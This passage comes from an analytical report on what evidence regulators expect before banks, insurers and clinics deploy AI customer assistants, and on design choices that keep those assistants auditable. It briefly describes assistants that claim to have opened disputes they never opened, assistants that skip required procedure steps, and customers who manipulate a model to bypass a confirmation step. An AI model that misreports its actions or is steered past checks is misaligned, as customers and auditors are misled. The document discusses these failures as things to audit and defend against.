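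Lawyers disagree about how much the paper helps. In the opinion piece *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, Rundle (2026), a partner at the firm BCLP, argues that the findings do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms. If both are right, approvers face closer scrutiny against a standard that a specialist in the field finds unclear.

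The newest document, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), dated 24 November, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms that develop or deploy agentic products. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that the FCA's demands include transparent communication with consumers. A bank whose assistant opens disputes should assume that the document applies to it, even if the assistant acts only after the customer confirms. At a minimum, transparency seems to require that the assistant say "I've opened a dispute for you" only when the dispute exists. An auditor can test that by matching every such sentence in the log against the dispute system's records.

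### Insurers in the EU and the United States

An insurer might run a similar assistant that takes a customer's report of a burst pipe and opens a claim. The most relevant EU document is the opinion on AI governance and risk management that the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published in August 2025. EIOPA addressed it to the national supervisors who examine insurers. It covers AI systems that the EU AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk, which should include most customer assistants.

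The opinion explains how EIOPA reads existing insurance law when an insurer uses AI, and it creates no new duties. EIOPA expects stricter controls where the possible harm is greater. The opinion's headings are fairness, data governance, documentation and record keeping, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. EIOPA wants insurers to document their training and testing data and their modelling methods well enough for others to reproduce and trace the work. An insurer could document all of this and still be unable to show an auditor investigating a complaint what answer the customer with the burst pipe received from the model.

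EIOPA accepts that some models are hard to explain and allows insurers to compensate with measures such as guardrails and closer human oversight. This seems sensible, but it means an insurer can satisfy EIOPA's opinion with good controls around a model whose individual answers nobody can explain. An auditor should therefore check that the controls work, not just that they exist.

American insurers answer to state regulators. The regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states had issued a version of it by late 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should keep a written programme for their AI systems that covers governance, risk controls and suppliers. The bulletin also lists the documents that a regulator may request in an examination.

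For predictive models, the bulletin uses terms closer to those of the old audit than any of the banking documents do. It asks insurers to assess qualities such as repeatability, reproducibility, traceability and drift, where appropriate, and whether others can audit those measurements. But it describes a predictive model as one that finds patterns in past data to support a decision, for example by estimating whether a claim is fraudulent, and a language model that writes to customers does not fit that description well. The bulletin covers generative AI under the broader category of AI systems. The written programme applies to that category, but the list of qualities applies less clearly.

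State regulators have also written an evaluation tool, a set of questionnaires that an examiner can send to an insurer, and twelve states began piloting it in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI the insurer uses, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. An insurer's internal auditor could fill in the questionnaires as a rehearsal. For a chat assistant, the high-risk part will probably be the hardest, because the insurer has to decide whether a system that opens claims but does not settle them counts as high-risk.

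### The EU AI Act, and a more direct text from Hong Kong

The EU AI Act is the main example of AI-specific rules, which the FCA has declined to write. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. In finance, these include systems that assess whether a person is creditworthy, or that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions and opens card disputes does neither, but it would become high-risk if the bank also let it score customers for a loan. An auditor should therefore check the assistant's permitted tool calls against the Act's list of high-risk uses, and check again whenever somebody adds a tool.

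A high-risk system must record events automatically throughout its life, and the firm using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The system's design must also let people oversee it, which includes interpreting and overriding its output and stopping the system. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the financial uses just described, but the 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027.

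The duty for ordinary customer assistants is much lighter, and it did start on 2 August 2026. The provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system unless it is obvious. A bank counts as the provider if it has an assistant built and puts it into service under its own name. Providers of systems that generate text must also mark the output so that software can detect its origin, though the amendments gave providers of systems already on the market a few extra months to do so. The Act therefore requires the $480 customer's bank to show a notice at the start of the chat and put a technical mark on the text, but it does not require the bank to keep the conversation.

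The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, Hong Kong's banking supervisor, was more direct in its August 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI. While such applications were at an early stage, it wanted a person to retain control of decisions so that the model's output was accurate and not misleading. It also wanted banks, as far as practicable, to let customers opt out of generative AI or ask for a human to step in. An auditor can check these points in an afternoon by looking for the button that reaches a person and the record of who reviewed what. But a person cannot read 100,000 replies a day before they go out, so a bank of this size would have to limit the assistant's role or argue over what "control" requires.

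### Whether general principles are enough

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the finance ministry over their handling of AI. Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services* reports that the committee lacked confidence in the country's position. The committee thought the British approach left too much unexplained, and asked the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. According to LawFuel, firms liked the FCA's promise not to add AI rules but struggled to work out how existing rules applied to untested situations.

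TheCityUK's response to the Mills Review, *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail financial*, asks for targeted clarity about specific uses, particularly where unregulated technology companies are involved. Some of the industry lobby group's members wanted non-binding worked examples, while others wanted clarification only for clearly defined problems supported by evidence. They presumably worry that illustrative examples will become rules once supervisors start measuring firms against them.

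The Mills Review mostly favours principles over detailed rules. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) notes that it proposes no separate AI rulebook, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quote its description of the current framework as a "credible foundation". A good argument for this approach is that a duty to deliver good outcomes applies equally to a decision tree, a classifier and a language model. A bank cannot escape that duty by changing technology, whereas it can escape the US model risk guidance that way. Detailed AI rules also tend to be delayed, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties by sixteen months. Still, the review expects mismatches between the framework and the technology as systems grow more autonomous, and it doubts that full autonomy would fit the present framework at all.

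The main argument against relying on principles is that an approver has to sign before the launch, while evidence of poor outcomes comes after customers have had them. Suppose 2% of the bank's 5 million yearly conversations concern an unrecognised payment, and the assistant misses one in a hundred of those. Each year, 1,000 customers would have no dispute opened. The Consumer Duty clearly requires the bank to find and help them, but the approver cannot learn from it whether an expected 1,000 should stop the launch, or how that figure compares with the bot the assistant replaces.

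AI-specific rules would not necessarily settle what evidence is enough either. The EU's rules impose a disclosure duty for ordinary assistants but set no acceptable error rate. Approvers lack something closer to a set of worked numbers: how many missed disputes are tolerable, how long to keep a conversation, and which model updates need a new approval. The FCA could publish these as examples under its existing rules. Until a regulator does, a bank will have to choose its own figures and write down its reasons before it sees the test results, because people who choose a threshold afterwards tend to set it just below the assistant's score.

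The table shows what each regulator expects for each of the six assurance properties. The US bank column applies only to models the guidance covers, such as an intent classifier, and the AI Act column applies only to high-risk systems.

| Assurance property | US bank model guidance | FCA, with Mills Review proposals | EIOPA opinion | US state insurance bulletin | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
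| Prior approval | Validation of the model, generally before first use; no approval of each reply | An accountable senior manager; no approval of each reply | Clear responsibility within the insurer; no approval of each reply | A written programme with management oversight | Assessment of the system before it goes on the market |
| Exhaustive testing | Testing in proportion to complexity and materiality | Monitoring and testing of customer outcomes | Checks of accuracy and robustness | Validation, testing and retesting | Testing against measures set in advance |
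| Repeatability | No specific expectation | No specific rule; Mills notes that answers vary | Records that allow others to reproduce the modelling work | Assessment for predictive models, where appropriate | No requirement of identical answers |
| Traceability | Documentation of design choices and data | Mills proposes traceable authority, actions and results | Records of data and methods; explanations that suit the reader | Assessment for predictive models, where appropriate | Automatic logs that make the system's operation traceable |
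| Change comparison | Validation that reflects the frequency and scope of changes | Monitoring for drift; Mills wants more than one-off validation | Controls throughout the system's life | Checks for drift | A new assessment after a substantial modification |
| Complete record | Inventory and documentation of models, not of conversations | Evidence of outcomes; Mills proposes standards for auditing agents | Documentation of the system, with no set list of conversation data | Documents that an examiner may request | Event logs, for at least six months |

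## Finding out what evidence health regulators expect

Health regulators sometimes examine an assistant before patients use it, which banking regulators rarely do before customers use one. This is because software can be a medical device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many devices before patients get them. Anyone approving a health assistant therefore has to first determine whether it is a medical device, a clinical communication or an administrative service. A clinical communication is a message about a patient's own health, and some states regulate these messages whether or not a medical device produced them.

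The FDA sorts software by function, so one assistant can have some functions that are devices and others that are not. For example, a patient might write to a clinic's assistant, "My chest has felt tight since yesterday. Can I see someone on Thursday, and will my plan cover it?" The assistant could book the appointment and look up the coverage. It could also tell the patient that Thursday is soon enough, or treat the message as a sign of panic attacks and start a course of therapy.

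### Booking an appointment and answering a coverage question

Federal law excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility from the definition of a device. The statute's examples include appointment schedules, billing information and eligibility for health benefits. The FDA therefore expects no evidence for an assistant that only books appointments and answers questions about coverage. But a patient may get a large bill if the assistant wrongly says that their plan covers a scan. If an insurer runs the assistant, the state insurance bulletin applies. A clinic has to set its own tests, such as comparing a sample of answers with the plan documents.

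The exclusion stops applying when the assistant does something other than administrative work. "Thursday is soon enough" is a judgement about how urgent the chest symptoms are, even if it appears in a booking confirmation. A generative assistant might write this despite an instruction not to. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA counts uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks of generative AI. An auditor of a booking assistant should search its replies for medical advice before accepting that it is administrative.

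### Advising on symptoms

The main document is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), guidance on software that helps people make medical decisions. It explains a legal exclusion with four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms or clinical guidelines. Its recommendations must go to a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for them independently.

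An assistant that advises patients fails the third condition. Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. In January the FDA relaxed its policy for some software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, but only where the recommendation goes to a professional, so a vendor cannot rely on this change for a patient chatbot.

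The clinic could instead have the assistant draft advice for a nurse, who decides what to send. This might meet the third condition, but the nurse would need to be able to review the basis for the advice, not just approve it. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the software, what data they used and how the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also point out missing information, such as whether the patient has a heart condition. Even then, the chest message would probably fall outside the exclusion, because the FDA thinks professionals are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation when a decision is urgent.

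Some devices still go unreviewed because the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for certain low-risk functions. It has a separate policy, revised in January, for general wellness products, which encourage healthy habits. Developers relying on that policy should avoid features that imply diagnosis or medical management, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*. The policy could cover an assistant that suggests a regular bedtime, but not one that assesses chest tightness.

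The FDA has not decided what evidence it wants for generative devices that do need review. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. According to the agency's web page for the paper, it does not set out even proposed expectations for evidence. The paper is still the best available guide to the agency's thinking, and in it the FDA acknowledges that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs for the usual testing to be practical.

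The FDA is considering a two-part assessment for generative AI medical devices that resembles how doctors qualify. The first part would be a kind of exam covering clinical knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour, communication and generalisability, which includes working equally well for different groups of patients (Digital Health Insights, *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). The second part would check the device in something closer to practice. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists options including running it on past patients' data and "shadow deployment", where the device runs in a real clinic but nobody acts on its output. The FDA would judge the finished product, not the language model inside it, and might compare it with a median clinician.

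For the chest message, a developer could collect past patient messages and ask a panel of nurses to agree on how urgent each one was. The most important result would be how often the assistant told someone with an urgent problem to wait, compared with how often a typical nurse does.

Lenz, who works at a law firm that specialises in FDA matters, objects that the paper does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose output varies, even though developers are supposed to derive their pass marks from those requirements. Approvers in banking have much the same problem with missed disputes. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that it has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do so.

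The FDA may take a while to answer. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to key guidance only years later, and that formal policy on generative devices could also take months or years.

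The EU and the UK also start from the maker's intended purpose. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into at least class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. Great Britain's rules come from older EU law, which lets makers of some lower-risk software declare compliance without an outside assessment. A symptom adviser might therefore need an outside assessment in Germany but not in England. Booking software is not a medical device in either place.

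### What the FDA has cleared

The closest thing to a precedent is UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA cleared it in December 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company describes UpDoc as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models", according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose using starting doses, maximum doses and blood glucose targets entered by the patient's clinician.

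The FDA's public summary of the evidence, *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, lists no clinical study. UpDoc submitted software tests, a risk analysis, cybersecurity documents and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. Under a change plan that the FDA agreed to in advance, every update must pass all its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the step that could do the most harm stays repeatable.

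The conversation is harder to assess from this summary, which describes a "Conversation Service" but does not mention a language model. Patients can report their glucose readings by voice, but the summary does not report how often the app records the wrong number. Even a perfectly repeatable algorithm will give the wrong dose if it receives 210 when the patient said 120. The company may well have tested for such errors, but an auditor at a clinic would have to ask for the results.

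The government does not seem to count UpDoc as a generative device. In September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. The most likely explanation is that the agency cleared a dose calculator and treated the conversation as a way of entering data. If so, a developer who wants the model itself to give medical advice can learn little from the UpDoc case.

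### Delivering therapy

The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used an AI chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Many of these chatbots are general-purpose products that the FDA does not regulate. But an assistant that a health organisation offers as a treatment for depression is a medical device, because it is software intended to treat a psychiatric condition.

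In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence such a device should need. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records the committee's answers about several hypothetical products. The first was a prescription therapy, based on a language model, for adults with major depression who were not seeing a therapist. Committee members wanted trials that excluded as few patients as possible and compared the therapy with something better than a waiting list. They wanted the trials to measure patients' daily functioning, their scores on a depression questionnaire, and how often the device misses a sign of danger. They also wanted testing to begin under a clinician's supervision.

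The committee wanted stricter conditions for each riskier version. It would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed, with evidence as strong as for supervised use. A device that made the diagnosis itself would need to agree closely with clinicians and rule out other illnesses, which members thought current systems could not reliably do. For patients aged 21 or under, they wanted large trials with specialists in young people's mental health. The committee only advises the FDA, so these conditions are not requirements, but they are far more specific than the discussion paper.

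Speakers at the meeting disagreed about products marketed as wellness tools. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, argued that existing rules deal with the main risks of low-risk apps. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the research group NCHR, replied in effect that these apps can't be treated as a separate low-risk category, because a vulnerable user can go quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The Tessa study supports her point, since most of its users were never screened to exclude people who already seemed ill.

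The FDA can clear digital therapies based on trial evidence. In October 2026 it cleared Motivista, a prescription smartphone treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, for use alongside a clinician's care. Kuntz (2026) reports in *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* that a phase 3 trial supported the decision.

A generative therapy can now also reach some patients before the FDA has authorised it. In a pilot called TEMPO, the agency does not enforce premarket authorisation requirements for selected makers, who collect data from real use. One of these makers, Limbic, has a voice agent that gives 20-minute therapy sessions by phone under clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The pilot is limited to 40 makers across four areas of care, and patients must give enhanced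 consent, according to *Access Unlocked Part 2*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. Makers join the pilot to gather evidence, so an approver should not accept participation as proof that a product works.

### Woebot, and two bots that stayed scripted

TEMPO came too late to help Woebot, a chatbot that taught cognitive behavioural therapy techniques in sentences written by company staff. The company closed the app in June 2025. Its founder, the psychologist Alison Darcy, told the news site STAT that this was mainly because meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation was costly and difficult. She added that the agency had not worked out how to regulate large language models, so a generative version had no clear route to market.

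Founders have reasons to blame a regulator for a failed business, but the FDA's own documents support the second point, since the agency was still asking basic questions a year later. The two problems may also be connected through insurance coverage. Bradley Karlin of ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, told the advisory committee that insurers tend to favour prescription products the FDA has cleared and did not yet cover standalone conversational tools.

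Researchers in Australia are still evaluating scripted bots. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed users of a free bot that teaches short exercises such as mindful breathing. Over the first six months in each country, 230 people completed the main survey. They rated their satisfaction at 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada. People who answered questions before and after an exercise reported very small to large changes in mood and body image.

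These are weak grounds for thinking that JEM helps people. The bot ran more than 8,000 sessions in those months, and users who liked it were probably more willing to fill in a survey. The study had no comparison group and did not measure symptoms of eating disorders. Users reported no harm, but they were anonymous and nobody monitored the conversations. JEM's handling of messages that it cannot match to a stored answer does look better than Tessa's. It replies that it is a simple bot, suggests the buttons and gives crisis contacts, so it does not respond with praise to a message it could not match.

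The evidence for a related bot, ED ESSI, is stronger. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 60 people waiting for eating disorder treatment to either a 30-minute session with the bot or information sheets on the same topics. Over three months, symptoms fell more in the bot group, with small to moderate effects. When a treatment place came up, 28 of the 30 people in the bot group took it, compared with 21 of 30 in the other group.

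The trial was small, and everyone knew which group they were in, which can affect how people answer questionnaires. If one fewer person in the bot group had started treatment, that difference would not have been statistically significant. The researchers excluded people at high medical or psychiatric risk. Still, the trial provides evidence about whether patients got better, which the six checks on a decision tree cannot.

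Trial results also stay valid longer for a scripted bot. New ED ESSI patients will get the same sentences as the trial participants until somebody edits them. Sharp and colleagues warned in their 2023 editorial that results from rule-based bots may not carry over to AI bots, and that an AI bot's results may not hold after a software upgrade. A generative bot can succeed in a supervised trial, as Therabot has, but its maker then has to show that the version on sale still behaves like the one in the trial.

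### State laws on health assistants

States regulate some of what the FDA leaves alone. A California law in force since January 2025 applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. In an online chat, the notice must stay visible throughout. Messages about appointments and billing are exempt, as are any that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. A clinic can therefore either include the notice or have a professional review each message, and a clinic that sends many messages will choose the notice.

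Illinois went further in August 2025. Its law allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI to draft a treatment plan if they review and approve it, but they may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or, even with review, talk to clients therapeutically. The FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules in TEMPO would probably not make an AI therapy session lawful in Illinois.

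Utah's 2025 law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI. It exempts software that only gives scripted output. It also gives suppliers a legal defence against some claims if they file a safety policy with the state, follow it, and keep documents on the models, the training data and their efforts to make the bot safe. Only this one of the three laws rewards suppliers for keeping technical records. Those records describe how the supplier built the bot rather than what it told each patient.

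None of the three AI laws, as enacted, requires a clinic to keep the chat itself. Ordinary medical records law may require it if the conversation counts as part of the patient's record, and the clinic should settle that before launch. Otherwise it could comply with the AI laws and still have no copy of a reply that told a patient with chest tightness to wait before seeking care.

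## Choosing which decisions the model may make

Regulators mostly let banks, insurers and clinics decide what evidence is enough to approve an assistant. How much evidence they can produce depends on which decisions they let the model make, which they choose before any testing. A bank can let a language model interpret the $480 message and keep the dispute procedure in ordinary code, or it can let the model run the whole conversation.

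Actions and wording need separate treatment. If the bank opens a dispute for the wrong payment, the error stays in its systems until someone reverses it, while a clumsy sentence about the dispute usually does no harm. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose a way to decide where a check belongs in software development, and it also applies to customer assistants. Before the model runs, people list the properties of its result that later steps depend on. Two results y and y′ are equivalent if π(y) = π(y′), where π picks out only those properties. For a dispute, π might pick out the customer, the payment, the reason and the confirmation. Two quite different chats are then equivalent if they end in the same confirmed dispute, and code has to check those four values before the dispute system accepts the case.

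Wording fits this scheme less well because some sentences also have consequences. If the assistant tells a customer that a deadline is a month later than it is, the customer may lose money even though every dispute record is correct.

The designs below, except the last, are ordered by how much the model does, starting with one in which it only picks approved text. In the last design, the model writes code before launch and takes no part in running the procedure.

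### Picking an approved reply

The most cautious option is to replace a retrieval-template bot's classifier with a language model. The bank's software sends the model the conversation and a numbered list of approved replies, and the model returns the number of one reply. Ordinary code rejects any output not on the list and shows the fallback text instead. For the $480 message, the model should return the number of the reply about unrecognised payments, which has a button for the dispute form.

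Unlike many classifiers, a language model can use the whole conversation. If a customer asks about a card payment and then writes "no, I never made it", a classifier that sees only the second message has very little information to work with.

Actions are as easy to audit as in a decision tree, because the customer presses a button and ordinary code carries out the action. The wording keeps and loses the same audit properties as in any retrieval-template bot, except that it may be slightly less repeatable. Mandl and colleagues note that a hosted language model can give different results even under settings meant to prevent this, partly because the provider groups requests into changing batches. The same borderline message could therefore get different texts at different times.

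This design fails in the familiar way, by giving an approved reply to the wrong question. It also has no reply to a follow-up question that no writer expected. If a bank lets the model string several replies together, the model can produce combinations that no one has approved. Two hundred texts give nearly 8 million ordered sequences of three, and an officer who has approved every text has not approved "You don't need to do anything" straight after "Please report this within two days".

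### Turning the message into commands

In the system that Bocklisch and colleagues described in 2024, the model translates each message into short commands, and ordinary code carries them out. Developers write each procedure, called a flow, as a list of steps. The seven kinds of command include `StartFlow`, which begins a flow; `SetSlot`, which fills in a detail; `Clarify`, which makes the assistant ask which of several tasks the customer means; and `HumanHandoff`, which transfers the customer to a person. The model translates "I want to transfer $55 to John" into a command to start the transfer flow and two more to fill in the recipient and the amount.

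A flow for the card dispute might look like this:

```
dispute_payment:
  find payments that match the amount
    none found: hand over to a person
  ask the customer to pick the payment
  show the details and ask for confirmation
    no: end without opening a dispute
  call open_dispute
    case number returned: show "Your dispute is open"
    no case number: hand over to a person
```

The $480 message would become `StartFlow(dispute_payment)` and `SetSlot(amount, 480)`. A tester can send those commands to the code without the model and reach all four endings in a few minutes. For given commands, the procedure therefore keeps all six properties for actions, provided the log stores the message, the commands and the dispute system's response. The customer sees "Your dispute is open" only if a case number exists. After a complaint, the auditor can tell from the commands whether the model misread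 the message or the code handled the commands incorrectly.

The main weakness is that when the model chooses the wrong procedure, the code still runs it exactly as written. If the model classifies the $480 message as a disagreement with a shop instead of a fraud report, the code opens a dispute with the shop and leaves the card active, so the thief can keep spending. A confirmation screen catches some of these errors, but only if it states the consequence ("your card will stay active") and the customer reads it.

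Bocklisch and colleagues compared two versions of an assistant for a travel rewards account on 71 scripted conversations. The command-based version, which used GPT-4, passed 68, and the intent-based version passed 34. Ambiguous messages, such as the single word "card", are very hard for intent-based bots, whereas the command-based version asks which card task the customer wants. The comparison somewhat favours the command-based version because its makers built both, although they used the same tests to guide each. A more important limitation for an auditor is that the conversations varied in what customers did but hardly at all in how they phrased it, so the result is weak evidence about misread messages.

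Commands also limit what a hostile customer can achieve. No command deletes a step from a flow, so a customer can't skip the confirmation by manipulating the model. They might still get a false detail into a slot, so the code should look up anything important, such as who owns the card.

By default, Rasa sends customers approved templates, so the wording is as easy to audit as in a retrieval-template bot. Rasa also offers an optional step in which a model rephrases each template to suit the conversation. Bocklisch and colleagues warn that the rephrased sentence may not keep the template's exact meaning. A bank that uses this step gets a friendlier tone but no longer approves the wording before customers read it, so "we may refund you" could become "we'll refund you".

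Wells Fargo uses a similar split in Fargo, the assistant in its mobile app. In VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, the bank's chief information officer, Chintan Mehta, says the model only identifies the customer's intent and details such as which account they mean. The bank's software removes personal information before it calls Google's Flash 2.0 model, and the bank's own systems do everything after that. Customers use Fargo to send money, pay bills and check their spending, and it has passed a billion interactions, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Says Convenience and Personalization Drive Adoption of Virtual Assistant*. That count doesn't measure how often Fargo interprets requests correctly.

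American Banker's *How Wells Fargo is deploying the White House's AI Bill of Rights* describes a coded rule for when the assistant misunderstands a customer. If the same intent and details come up in two or three turns, the assistant admits that it does not understand and offers a person. Such a rule would have broken some of the loops customers described to the CFPB, and a tester can check it completely. Wells Fargo also says more generally that its technologists design AI with auditability and oversight, but an auditor would still have to confirm this from the logs.

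*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that NatWest's researchers built for almost exactly the $480 case. The agent writes its own questions to customers about a suspicious payment, then classifies the case as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive so that the bank can send it to the right team. The researchers tested it on about 3,000 simulated customers built from phone transcripts and past cases. Its classification accuracy was up to 30.6% higher than that of the bank's older phone menu, and 16% higher when specialists played the customers. The paper gives only gains over the old system, so an approver can't tell how many fraud victims would still reach the wrong team. It also describes the agent as "deployed", though these results come from simulations and staff tests.

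Because there are only four possible outcomes, the bank can approve and test everything that happens after the model picks a label. But the questions are free text, so nobody can list them all in advance. One of the agent's input checks blocks messages that are not in English, which reduces what the bank has to test but shuts out some of the customers a language model should help most.

In healthcare, the diabetes app UpDoc is similar, because a misheard glucose reading affects its fixed dosing algorithm the way a wrong command affects a bank's flow.

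An auditor should also ask what happens when no flow matches. In the NeMo Guardrails toolkit (Rebedea et al., 2023), a model summarises what the user wants in a short phrase, the software looks for a flow that begins with that phrase, and a model writes the reply that the flow calls for. If no flow matches, the model generates the next step itself. In the paper's example, a travel assistant with a flow for bus tickets should generate a similar one for flights. At a bank, the model could improvise a procedure for disputed direct debits from the one for disputed card payments, although the rules may differ.

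The models of the time often missed matches. On 231 banking queries, the best model produced the expected phrase for 77%, or 82% if near matches counted. With only one stored example per intent, the exact-match rate fell to 50%. Today's models would presumably do better, but a bank that uses this kind of toolkit should still send unmatched messages to a person or a fixed reply, and test that routing before launch.

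### Writing the reply from approved sources

Code can handle the dispute while a model writes the messages to the customer, using only passages the bank has approved, such as its page on how long disputes take. One assistant can also combine designs. Ryt Bank's assistant has a model answer questions from approved passages but puts payments through coded checks.

This design is most useful for follow-up questions. A customer who has just opened a dispute may ask, "I'm abroad until the 20th, does that matter?", and probably no stored text will fit. According to *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026), generative systems handle more varied phrasing than rule-based chatbots and keep track of context between questions. They can also summarise a conversation before a human agent takes over, so the customer does not have to repeat it.

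Prior approval now covers the source passages but not the sentences the model writes from them. Given a correct passage about the ten-day limit for investigating debit card disputes, the model might leave out the 45-day exception and wrongly promise, "We'll finish our investigation within ten business days". It might also merge a passage about debit cards with one about credit cards, or use a page that somebody forgot to withdraw.

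Traceability is also weaker. An auditor can see from the log which passages the model received, but not whether they led to a particular sentence. If an editor changes "ten" to "twelve" on the source page, the auditor can see the edit but must sample replies to find its effect. Auditors can no longer test every possible wording or expect the same input to produce the same wording each time. The log can still record the passages and the reply in full, and assurance about the assistant's actions still depends on the rest of the design.

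Wording also seems harder for a model to get right than actions. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov et al., 2026) describes a system at the technology company T-Tech that suggests the next step to support staff, who accept or correct it. Over one week, staff accepted 87% of the suggested clicks on screen controls and 92% of the suggested transfers to another team, but only 51% of the suggested messages. Some of this is taste, since 37% of all rejections in a separate sample came from personal preferences or optional steps. Even so, if a company lets such a model write to customers directly, staff can no longer correct its messages before they are sent, and they were changing about half of them.

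A bank can protect the sentences that matter most by having code insert them word for word. The model would write the sympathetic opening and answer the question about travel, while the deadline, the amount and the customer's rights would come from approved text. Those sentences are still approved in advance and still have a named owner. The model can still contradict them elsewhere in the reply, so testers should read whole replies as well as check that the approved text is there.

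### Planning and calling tools behind coded checks

Customers often have several problems at once. Someone might write that they never made a $480 payment, that their wallet disappeared yesterday and that they fly home tomorrow with no other card. A model that plans its own steps can block the card, ask about other payments, open a dispute and look into emergency cash, in a sensible order, even if nobody has written a flow for that combination. This is the main argument for letting the model choose which tools to call and when.

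Code can still refuse individual actions. A check on `open_dispute` might require that the customer has logged in, that the payment is on their account, that no dispute is already open for it, and that they pressed a button confirming this payment. Code can verify a button press far more easily than it can interpret a reply like "yeah, think so". A tester can cover all 16 combinations of those four conditions, and an officer can approve the list of tools. Prior approval and exhaustive testing therefore remain possible for each permitted action, but the model chooses the order of actions.

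Checks of this kind can miss departures from the required procedure. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that a perfect checker keeps every conversation within the procedure if and only if a check runs, before the assistant acts, at every point where the assistant could first depart from that procedure. A check on `open_dispute` runs only when the model requests that call. If the model writes "I've opened a dispute for you" without requesting the call, the departure is in its message to the customer, so no check runs.

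Their system, PolicyGuide, is designed to cover more of those points. Before launch, a language model turns the written policy into a graph of steps, and people review the graph. During a conversation, a second model reads each new customer message before the assistant answers, finds the first incomplete step, and sends the assistant an instruction about it. Ordinary code stores the position in the graph. A customer's claim about eligibility counts only if a tool result confirms it.

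The researchers tested this on simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. They ran each task four times and counted it as passed only if all four runs succeeded. That standard is sensible for a bank, whose customers all deserve the same result. The average pass rate across the three areas rose from 42% to 62%. Retail results barely changed, and nearly all of the gain came from airline tasks (46% to 62%) and telecom tasks (19% to 61%), where the policy prescribes long sequences of diagnosis and repair.

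Putting the same graph into the assistant's instructions, without the second model, worked much less well. On a smaller set of retail tasks, the pass rate fell from 58% to 35%. A bank that has only written its dispute procedure into the prompt therefore has little basis for calling that procedure a control.

An assistant can also reach the right result after skipping a step. Two of the researchers listed the required steps for the telecom tasks in order and checked 160 runs against the list. With PolicyGuide, 56% of runs reached the right result with every step in order, compared with 18% for the unguided assistant. Among the guided runs that ended correctly, more than a third had missed or misplaced a step. At a bank, a similar error could leave a dispute that looks correct in the dispute system even though the customer never confirmed the payment.

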